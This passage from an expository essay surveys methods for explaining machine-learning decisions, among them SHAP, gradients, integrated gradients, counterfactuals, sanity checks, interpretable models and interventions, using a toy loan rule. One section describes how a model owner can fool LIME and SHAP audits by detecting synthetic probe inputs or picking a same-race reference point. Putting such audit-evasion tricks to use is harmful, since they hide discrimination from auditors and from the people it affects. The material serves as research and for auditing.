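Merrick and Taly show why this matters with an invented model for hiring furniture movers, which accepts all men, rejects all women and doesn't use lifting ability. In their data, 50% of candidates are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The average output is therefore 0.9, which leaves a difference of 0.1 to explain for a man who lifts well. If we fill in his sex at random from all candidates, being male gets the whole 0.1 and lifting gets nothing. If we fill it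 in from other good lifters, all of whom are men, then learning that he lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. Sex and lifting then get 0.05 each, although the model doesn't use lifting ability. Both results are correct arithmetic. The even split describes what someone could infer from each fact about the candidate, which is useful for some purposes, but an auditor looking for sex discrimination needs to know which facts the model uses.

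The number of sets S doubles with every added feature, so programs have to approximate. They can sample some of the orders, or use Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which turns the problem into a weighted linear fit like LIME's, except that the weights don't fall steadily with distance. With three features, every mixture of the applicant's values and the reference's gets a weight of 1/3. The applicant and the reference themselves get infinite weight, so the fit has to match both exactly.

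### Following the slope

Some models compute a smooth score, such as a probability, before any cut-off turns it into a decision. For these models, researchers can use the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature increases slightly while the others stay the same.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much it matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image I₀ its score for a class c is nearly so:

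S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the derivative of S_c at I₀.

The program takes the size of each pixel's derivative, using the largest of the three colour channels, and displays the results as an image called a saliency map. A small change to the brightest pixels would affect the score most. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to adjust weights. The user has to choose which score to follow, such as the score for "dog" or "cat".

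Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to find objects in photographs, although they had trained the network only on labels, not locations. In a 2013 competition, their method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training included locations. The maps evidently contain some information about where the object is.

A slope describes the effect of a small change in an input, which can differ from the input's total effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient method attributes nothing to x, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. A credit score could behave like this if extra income stopped helping above some level.

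Their solution, *integrated gradients*, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′. In practice, a program samples the slope at between 20 and 300 points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the pixels with large attributions clustered around the lesions.

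As with Shapley values, the user has to choose a baseline. The recommended baseline for images is a black picture, because it contains nothing to recognise. The formula then gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much its blackness affects the network's output. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the same problem with a grey baseline, which makes grey pixels appear to have no effect.

Integrated gradients can disagree with Shapley values even when both use the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0,0) and the input is (1,3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit. The Shapley method switches one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value and averages over both orders. The output changes only when the second feature switches, so each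 feature gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, say it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

None of this works on the lending rule, because a slope needs small changes and the rule has only yes-or-no features. Even if the lender recorded each applicant's income in pounds and kept the same threshold, the decision would change only at the threshold. The slope would be undefined there and zero everywhere else. Integrated gradients would also fail, because the method requires a continuous output, and adding up zero slopes can't account for the jump. Models made of decision trees have the same problem.

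Someone determined to take gradients would first have to invent a score for people with, say, half a long credit history. Two candidates are

F₁ = A × (B + C − BC) and F₂ = 1/(1 + exp(2.5 − 2A − B − C)).

With a cut-off of 0.5, F₁ and F₂ both reproduce all eight decisions. At (1,0,0), the slopes of F₁ are 0 for income, 1 for history and 1 for debt. The slopes of F₂ are in the ratio 2:1:1, so income matters most in F₂. The rule gives no reason to prefer either function, because it doesn't define a decision for half a credit history. A neural network does compute a score between its training cases, so its gradient describes how that score changes, but the applicant asked about the decision.

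### Changing the input until the decision changes

A counterfactual explanation gives a different input that would have produced a different output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender tells someone earning £30,000 a year that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The general form is that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The recipient doesn't need to know how the model works, and the company doesn't have to disclose it.

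Many changes would usually do, and the most useful ones tend to be small. Wachter and colleagues search for an input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here y′ is the output the applicant wanted, d is a measure of distance and λ is the penalty for missing the target. The program keeps increasing λ until it finds an input whose output is close enough to y′.

For the applicant, the target is 1. Let d be the number of features that change. Leaving her as she is gives a total of λ × 1 + 0 = λ. Changing her to (1,1,0) gives λ × 0 + 1 = 1, and so does changing her to (1,0,1). Changing both features gives 2. While λ is below 1, changing nothing gives the lowest total, but that doesn't explain the decision. Once λ is above 1, there are two equally good answers, a long history alone or low debt alone. If a program returns only one of them, the choice depends on some accident of the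 search, such as its starting point. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one might mention only something the person can't change.

The user's main choice is how to measure the distance between the original case and the altered one. Wachter and colleagues tested their counterfactual method on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average and LSAT score. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an LSAT score of 39 and a slightly above-average prediction. The program looked for the smallest change that would make the prediction exactly average. When it measured distance in raw units, it lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the LSAT score. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than test scores, so a large fall in grades counts as a small change in raw units.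 When the program rescaled each feature by how much it varies among students, it lowered the LSAT score to 34 and barely changed the grade average. For another student, the raw distance produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" measures the distance between the original case and an altered one by adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by its median absolute deviation, a measure of the feature's typical spread. This distance favours explanations that change only a few features, which are easier to read. It doesn't suit yes-or-no features very well. If a lender recorded credit history only as short or long, and most past applicants had short histories, the median absolute deviation would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. The lender would then have to decide for itself how many paid-off debts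 are equivalent to a longer history.

In the same test, the program's first counterfactuals gave students fractional and negative values for race, which the data records only as 0 or 1. When the programmers allowed only those two values, every counterfactual for a black student changed the student's race to white, which shows that race affected those predictions. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect, because it shows only one way to change the output and there may be others.

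### What the numbers leave out

Income has received weights of 0 and 0.75 and scores of 0 and +5/24, and neither of the nearest counterfactuals involves it. All of these results are correct. Income is irrelevant among people who differ from the applicant in one respect, because losing it wouldn't have changed her refusal, but it is the dominant feature across everyone who might apply, because nobody gets a loan without it. A lender could truthfully tell her either, and she would draw very different conclusions about what the lender cares about.

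Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the opaque one and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. They also prove that an explanation fitted in one neighbourhood always does badly in some other neighbourhood, unless the opaque model is simple enough for the linear model to match everywhere. For example, the weights 0, 1 and 1 are perfect for the four people we fitted them to, but they give (0,1,1) a total of 2, even though the lender refuses that person. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first naming a neighbourhood.

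No linear fit matches the lending rule in every case. The fit with the smallest maximum error has weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 and a constant of −1/3, and it is still off by 1/3 on some decisions. Its weights are in the same 2:1:1 ratio as those in the points system, which reproduces the rule only because it also has a cut-off.

The scores also don't show how the features combine. If the lender ignored income and approved anyone with a long history or low debt, the weights would still be 0, 1 and 1, and the Shapley values against (1,1,1) would also stay the same. The rule "A or (B and C)" would also give the weights 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, but it would have approved the applicant. She can exclude that rule only because she knows the lender refused her. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic a network uses.

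We can measure how much an explanation tells her by counting the lending rules that remain possible. Three yes-or-no features allow 256 different rules. Her being refused leaves 128 of them possible, and the two counterfactuals reduce these to 32. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, defining an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs by more than the output alone does. The paper proves that gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals can all fail this test when the model may be arbitrarily complex, and can pass it when the recipient knows that the model is simple in some suitable way.

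Background knowledge helps the applicant in the same way. If she also knows that a higher income, a longer history or lower debt never counts against anyone, the two counterfactuals leave only five possible rules. All five treat people with sufficient income exactly as her lender does, and differ only in how they treat people whose income is too low.

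## How post-hoc accounts go wrong

In the loan example we can check every score against the rule. For a large network, researchers need indirect tests, such as changing the network and seeing whether the explanation changes too.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A map that picks out the shape of a bird may therefore seem to explain why a network answered "bird", even though it would look much the same whatever the network had learned.

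Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests for this. In the *model randomisation test*, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. In the *data randomisation test*, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

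Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did GradCAM, which follows the slope back to a late layer instead of to the pixels. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of the bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost at once, a change that anyone looking only at the map's brightness would have missed.

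Later work has weakened the case against the methods that failed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that most of the test pictures contain a single object in the centre. A random network may respond to that object because there is nothing else in the picture, and a trained network should respond to it too, so two similar maps may both be right. They built tasks in which the two networks ought to differ. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, and only one of them, such as an espresso next to a baboon, determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

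A method can also pass the randomisation test by producing noise. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that a noise generator would score very well on a standard measure of similarity, because two maps of random dots have nothing in common. They add that a good map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so no map should start to highlight it. In a different test, they blurred parts of each image and recorded how much the output changed. Guided backpropagation predicted those changes much better than plain or integrated gradients did, even though it had failed the randomisation test.

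The result also depends on how researchers compare the maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the model randomisation test on 565 images. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the pixels quite differently once the weights were random, but on two of the networks the outlines in their maps still had a correlation of about 0.86 with those in the original maps. Both methods divide a picture into patches based only on its content, so the edges of the patches appear in the map whatever the network does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Given Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, they are necessary only for tasks where a trained network should respond to something that a random one doesn't.

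### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all ignored differences in the size of the scores, because LIME and SHAP use different scales, but worried when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

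Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens, using six methods and four datasets. For a network trained on seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was worse for news articles, where for most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. With photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, gave unrelated rankings of the pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

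Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, just as income correctly had different weights in different neighbourhoods of the loan example. Such disagreement does harm when someone reads the results as competing answers to one question and has no good way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

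More recent work has found that SHAP can give different explanations of the same decision when it is rerun. When a model has many features, SHAP fills in the missing ones from a random sample of past cases, and a new sample can produce different scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran it on the same trained models and people, with samples of 100. In one example, a neural network confidently classed a loan applicant as a bad risk. SHAP attributed this to the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan in the first run, and to her savings, current account and credit history in the second.

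That example is unusually bad for its dataset, where the leading feature stayed the same about 96% of the time. But on a larger dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same type of network had different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons. A better way of choosing the sample reduced this to 32.0%. Condensing the past cases into a few typical ones made the top features far more consistent between runs, but they then tended to differ from those SHAP produced using all the data, so repeatable scores are not necessarily close to the ones the user wanted. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting the spread, which is slow. In one of their set-ups, a single run for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

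*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that models that make the same predictions can have different SHAP scores, and they should if they work differently. Tests that use people as the standard need careful interpretation for a similar reason. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on chest X-rays in 2022, and all did significantly worse than radiologists. But if a network relies on the wrong part of an X-ray, a faithful map should highlight that part, even though a radiologist would not.

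### Explanations that hide a forbidden feature

A company can also cause these errors on purpose. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's owner can manipulate LIME and SHAP. Krishna and colleagues cite this work as evidence that these methods are open to "fair washing", in which a biased model comes with an explanation that makes it look unbiased.

Suppose the lender in the loan example illegally refuses applicants of one race and expects an auditor to use LIME. LIME submits invented applicants, and in a realistic dataset with dozens of features, many of them look odd, such as a 19-year-old with a thirty-year credit history. The lender could write a program that refuses people by race when an application looks real and otherwise follows the rule A and (B or C). The auditor would then get an explanation based on income, credit history and debt, even though race had decided the real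 cases.

With Shapley values, the lender might not even have to change its model. If it compares each applicant with a reference person of the same race, race will always score zero.

Researchers have since found other ways to do this. Günther and colleagues cite work on developing models that always come with harmless explanations, and a result that local explanations are hard to audit afterwards. An auditor who suspects discrimination would do better to submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in race and compare the decisions. That would expose the program above, but not a lender that used postcodes as a stand-in for race.

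### Why a score may be no better than a guess

People often use attributions to work out what would happen if a feature changed. In one study of cancer trials, researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had made no difference to the measured effect on survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be wrong for any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

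A method is *complete* if the scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some set of baseline cases:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

A feature attribution method is *linear* if, whenever a model only adds together a separate function of each feature, the method gives each feature the same score it would get if its function were the whole model.

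The theorem has three further conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value.
- At least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The model may be any member of a rich class, which must include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Suppose a model uses only income to score applicants for approval. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.5, and the baseline is a person who earns £50,000 and scores 0.7. Completeness alone fixes the attribution for income at 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. If the score rises steadily between the two incomes, a raise of £5,000 would take the applicant to 0.55. If the score instead falls to 0.45 at £35,000 before climbing to 0.7, the same raise would lower her score. The attribution is −0.2 in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution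 and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the class has both.

This is the sense in which a user may do no better than random guessing. Suppose the user has to decide from the attribution whether the model's output rises or falls as income increases slightly. Let the *specificity* be the lowest chance of recognising a rising model, whichever rising model it is, and the *sensitivity* be the lowest chance of recognising a falling one. The theorem states that

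specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, which adds up to 100%, and no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total. This is a worst-case result across all the possible models. It doesn't mean that the attribution scores are random, or that users are wrong half the time about the models they actually use. If the model is linear, for example, the attributions show its behaviour exactly.

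Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varying single features by up to a tenth of their range. They checked whether the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to chance on images. The tests used small changes, which favours methods that measure the effect of such changes. SHAP compares a case with others that may be very different from it. That comparison can be useful, but it doesn't tell an applicant whether a small raise would help.

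Someone who wants to know how income affects the output can change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs work, as long as the output can't change too abruptly. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect. For the lending rule, one run per feature would be enough.

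*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. To avoid the problem, it proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. In the loan example, a comparison with (1,1,1) splits the refusal into −1/2 for history and −1/2 for debt, as if each accounted for half of it. A single score of −1 for the pair would be more accurate, because the applicant would have been approved if either feature had been 1.

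### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain areas whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

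*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem. It cites cases in which several families of methods, including saliency maps, produced convincing explanations of random networks. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which means researchers should state what they want to estimate, report how uncertain the result is, and test it against alternatives.

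One alternative is that the explanation would fit a random network equally well. To test this, researchers measure how well the explanation fits the trained network, randomise the weights N times, and apply the same method to each random network. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1),

where k is the number of random networks for which the fit is at least as good. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For feature attributions, the measure of fit could be the correlation between the scores and what happens when someone actually changes the features.

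Méloux and colleagues tried this test on probes like the one that read the Othello board from a model's internal activity. They used the probes to see whether the language model BERT represents the sentiment of film reviews. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Many researchers would have taken the first result alone as a discovery. The words of a review already carry much of its sentiment, and even a network that has learned nothing preserves some of that information.

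A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If we switch off the second component, the network still works, so we might conclude that the first is responsible. If we switch off the first instead, we reach the opposite conclusion. More data of the same kind won't settle the matter, nor will preferring the simpler explanation, because the two are equally simple. We need a different experiment, such as forcing one component to 0 while the other keeps running. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all the candidate explanations if the evidence can't separate them.

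The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because a dead salmon doesn't judge emotions, whereas a random network does turn inputs into outputs. An accurate account of how it does so isn't a false discovery. The mistake is to conclude that the network has *learned* something. This mistake matters greatly to a scientist studying what BERT has learned, but less to an applicant who was refused a loan. If her lender used a network with random weights, she would still want a correct account of why it refused her, and she would have good grounds to complain. The paper's own experiments cover only probes. For attributions, it relies on earlier results, such as those of Adebayo and colleagues, which later work has qualified.

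Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements so far have been statistical remedies, such as random baselines, which researchers introduced one method at a time. This is their answer to critics who might say that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses.

### When a local explanation is informative

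Günther and colleagues work out how simple a model must be before each method's explanations narrow down its other predictions:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function | a function whose slope is small and changes slowly |
| Counterfactual | any smooth function | a function whose output can change only at a limited rate |
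| SHAP | any decision tree | a decision tree with few levels |

The gradient is the easiest to understand. An applicant can't use the slope at £30,000 to predict the result at £31,000 if the curve can bend arbitrarily sharply in between. If she knows that it bends only slowly, she can use the slope to estimate the effect of a small raise. A few more explanations don't solve this problem, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of them.

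Günther and colleagues blame the methods less than the attempt to describe an arbitrarily complicated function one case at a time. They consider this tolerable when engineers are looking for bugs, but not when a court or an applicant has to rely on the explanation. A lender could help by publishing a guarantee about its model with each explanation, such as a limit on how fast the score can change. But the guarantee has to suit the method. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients under a limit of this kind. In the income example, neither of the two possible curves is steep, so such a limit could allow both.

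### Agreement as evidence

People who can't obtain such a guarantee might compare several methods, as Schuster and Boge recommend, citing the biologist Richard Levins's saying that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". Each method would first need to be consistent on its own, and SHAP with small samples would often fail that test.

Agreement between explanation methods is good evidence mainly when the methods are independent. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about photographs in Krishna and colleagues' experiments, but both work by hiding patches and fitting a linear model to the results, so they could make many of the same errors. Agreement between either of them and a gradient method would be better evidence. Developers can also train a model so that different methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this, with a setting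 for how much they agree. The training might make the model simpler, in which case the agreement would be justified, but an outsider couldn't tell this from the agreement alone.

### Finding errors with attributions

Attributions have helped developers find faults, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". In a recent example from weather forecasting, *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining neural networks that model the atmosphere and oceans, and uses it to study a forecast of Hurricane Laura, which struck the United States in August 2020. Six hours after landfall, the network's predictions were good for temperature near the ground but poor for rainfall.

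Lucatelli and colleagues used integrated gradients to compare the network's temperature and rainfall predictions at one location. For temperature, the dominant input was the temperature in the same area six hours earlier. For rainfall, no input stood out. The highest scores went to temperature and pressure patterns at high altitude, which describe the storm's surroundings more than the storm itself. Moisture and wind, which are known to drive rainfall, scored little or nothing. Lucatelli and colleagues suggest that the network, which works on a coarse grid, may be associating rain with large weather patterns instead of using the processes that produce it.

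They present this as a hypothesis to test, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that a low score from integrated gradients doesn't show that the rainfall forecast is insensitive to moisture. The developers could test its sensitivity by changing the moisture in the input and rerunning the forecast.

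## Explanations read from the computation itself

Changing an input and running a model again shows how the output responds, but not how the model computes it. The two main ways to find out are to build a model that people can read and to trace how the parts of an existing network produce an output.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for the first option whenever a decision could seriously affect someone's life.

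1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates most of what the first one does.
2. If the imitation were perfect, the explanation would be a readable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the original.
3. So whenever people still need the original, the explanation is wrong about it somewhere.
4. People can't tell whether it is wrong about their own case, so they can't trust the explanation or the model behind it.
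5. A readable model needs no second model, because its own computation is the explanation.
6. For most high-stakes decisions, someone can build a readable model that is about as accurate as an opaque one.
7. So people should use the readable model.

Step 2 is true of an explanation that covers the whole model. If the rule A and (B or C) matched every decision of the lender's billion-weight network, the lender could use the rule instead of the network. But an explanation can also cover only some applicants. "With your income, a long credit history or low debt would have been enough" is correct for every applicant with sufficient income, but it couldn't replace the network because it doesn't cover anyone else. Step 3 therefore fails for explanations that state their limits.

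Rudin supports step 4 by pointing out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Some of those errors are easy to catch. The income-only rule approves the applicant whom the network refused, so running both on her case shows that the rule doesn't explain the refusal. A better argument for step 4 than the percentages is that an explanation can give the right output using the wrong features, which is harder to catch. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because the scores could depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

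Readable models also make ordinary mistakes less likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model that needs three entries. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see such an omission at once in a short list of rules.

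### The price in accuracy

Step 6 is the most disputed, because many researchers assume that readable models predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. One example is a model produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

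Credit scoring is another example. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting the data improved the predictions much more.

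Readable models can be hard to find, even though the Rashomon effect makes it likely that they exist. Rudin describes the search as minimising

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model),

where λ is the amount of accuracy we would give up to make the model one condition shorter. Checking every possible list of rules could take longer than anyone has, but CORELS rules out most of them mathematically and solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

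The choice of λ can decide who gets a loan. Suppose the training cases follow the lending rule, the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and size means the number of conditions. The full rule makes no mistakes and has three conditions, so its total is 3λ. The income-only rule gets one case in eight wrong, so its total is 0.125 + λ. The full rule has the lower total if λ is below 0.0625. At λ = 0.1 the income-only rule has the lower total, and it approves the applicant with sufficient income, a short history and high debt. The lender could explain that decision perfectly, but the full rule would have refused the loan.

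Lipton objects that a linear model with thousands of features is no more readable than a network, so a lender can't assume that choosing a linear model makes its decisions readable. The objection has little force against Rudin, who notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind and defines readability separately for each field. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that networks usually work on raw measurements, whereas linear models often match their performance only after engineers have combined those measurements into features that nobody can interpret individually. Some large models can still be read one decision at a time. A decision tree may be far too large to read in full, but any one applicant follows a short path through it.

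Lipton also warns that some arguments against opaque models would rule out any system that matched people at complex tasks. Rudin gives little evidence about such tasks, apart from some work on images. In that work, Rudin's colleagues gave a neural network an extra layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. It was about as accurate as the network without the layer. The comparisons determine the answer, but a network still computes how similar two heads are, and the user can't read that computation.

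### A language model with a readable last stage

Language models are harder to make interpretable because nobody has reduced conversation to a short list of rules. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the company Guide Labs to build interpretability into a language model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

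Most of Steerling is a transformer, the usual type of network for language. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, from which an ordinary model would directly score each possible token (a word or part of a word). Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of *known concepts*. There are more than 33,000 of these, including topics and tones of voice, and each was named before training began. The second, u, is a weighted sum of *unknown concepts*, which the model learns without labels. The third, ε, is the remainder. To teach the model the known concepts, Guide Labs used another program to label each short passage of the training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens in total, with the concepts that appear in it.

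The last layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is exactly the sum of what the concepts and the remainder contribute. Suppose a lender asks such a model for a decision, and "refuse" scores 3.0. Of that, 1.8 might come from a concept named "credit risk", 0.9 from unknown concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. Unlike a LIME score, the 1.8 involves no approximation and no choice of neighbourhood. But it doesn't show how the transformer computed that "credit risk" applied to this person. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

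The known and unknown concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the size of the scores, and for 89.3% after the company trained the model to follow instructions. Concepts named in advance must account for a smaller share. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model performed much worse without it. Some trade-off between readability and performance therefore remains.

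A name can also be incomplete, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a concept called "sports" that carries hidden information about gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, but a reader would misunderstand what had influenced the output. In one test, people saw the words most typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted it. The program's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the names make sense to people, but weaker evidence that each one captures everything its concept does inside the model.

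On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. On the harder of the two mathematics tests, Steerling scored 8.0% and the best of the others 31.4%. We can't tell from these scores how much readability reduced performance, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and Steerling's training text contained little mathematics. Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept stage, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Adding the stage reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Larger models also relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. These results suggest that Rudin's step 6 may hold for part of a language model, though not yet for the transformer, which does most of the computation.

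### Features, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how the parts of a network produce its behaviour, when nobody designed the network to be readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to the 1980s, although most of the work is much more recent. Researchers look for *features*, internal patterns that stand for something, such as a curve in a picture or a French word, and then for *circuits*, groups of connected features that carry out a task. They have found circuits for arithmetic in small models, and for working out which person in a sentence receives something.

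A tiny network for the loan example has two internal neurons, N and M. Both switch on exactly when the applicant has a long history or low debt. The network approves if income and N are both on, but M isn't connected to the output.

| | Decisions if we switch it off | Decision on (1,0,0) if we switch it on |
|---|---|---|
| N | everyone refused | approved |
| M | no change | refused |

Someone who only recorded the neurons' activity couldn't tell N from M, because both correlate perfectly with the decisions on applicants who have sufficient income. A probe could read "long history or low debt" from either. Madsen and colleagues make the same criticism of probes in general, that they show information is present but not that the model uses it. An *intervention*, in which researchers change an internal value and let the rest of the computation run, shows that the refusal depended on N being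 off.

An engineer with access to the internals can also tell the tiny network from the points system. The points system gives a total of four to someone with all three features and three to someone with only income and a long history, whereas in the tiny network N is on for both.

Interventions can mislead too. If a network has a backup for N, switching N off may change nothing, even though N was producing the behaviour. An intervention can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so its response reveals little about its usual behaviour. Injecting some of the rarer concepts into an early version of Steerling had no effect at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to training that never included such injections.

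### Whether single neurons are readable

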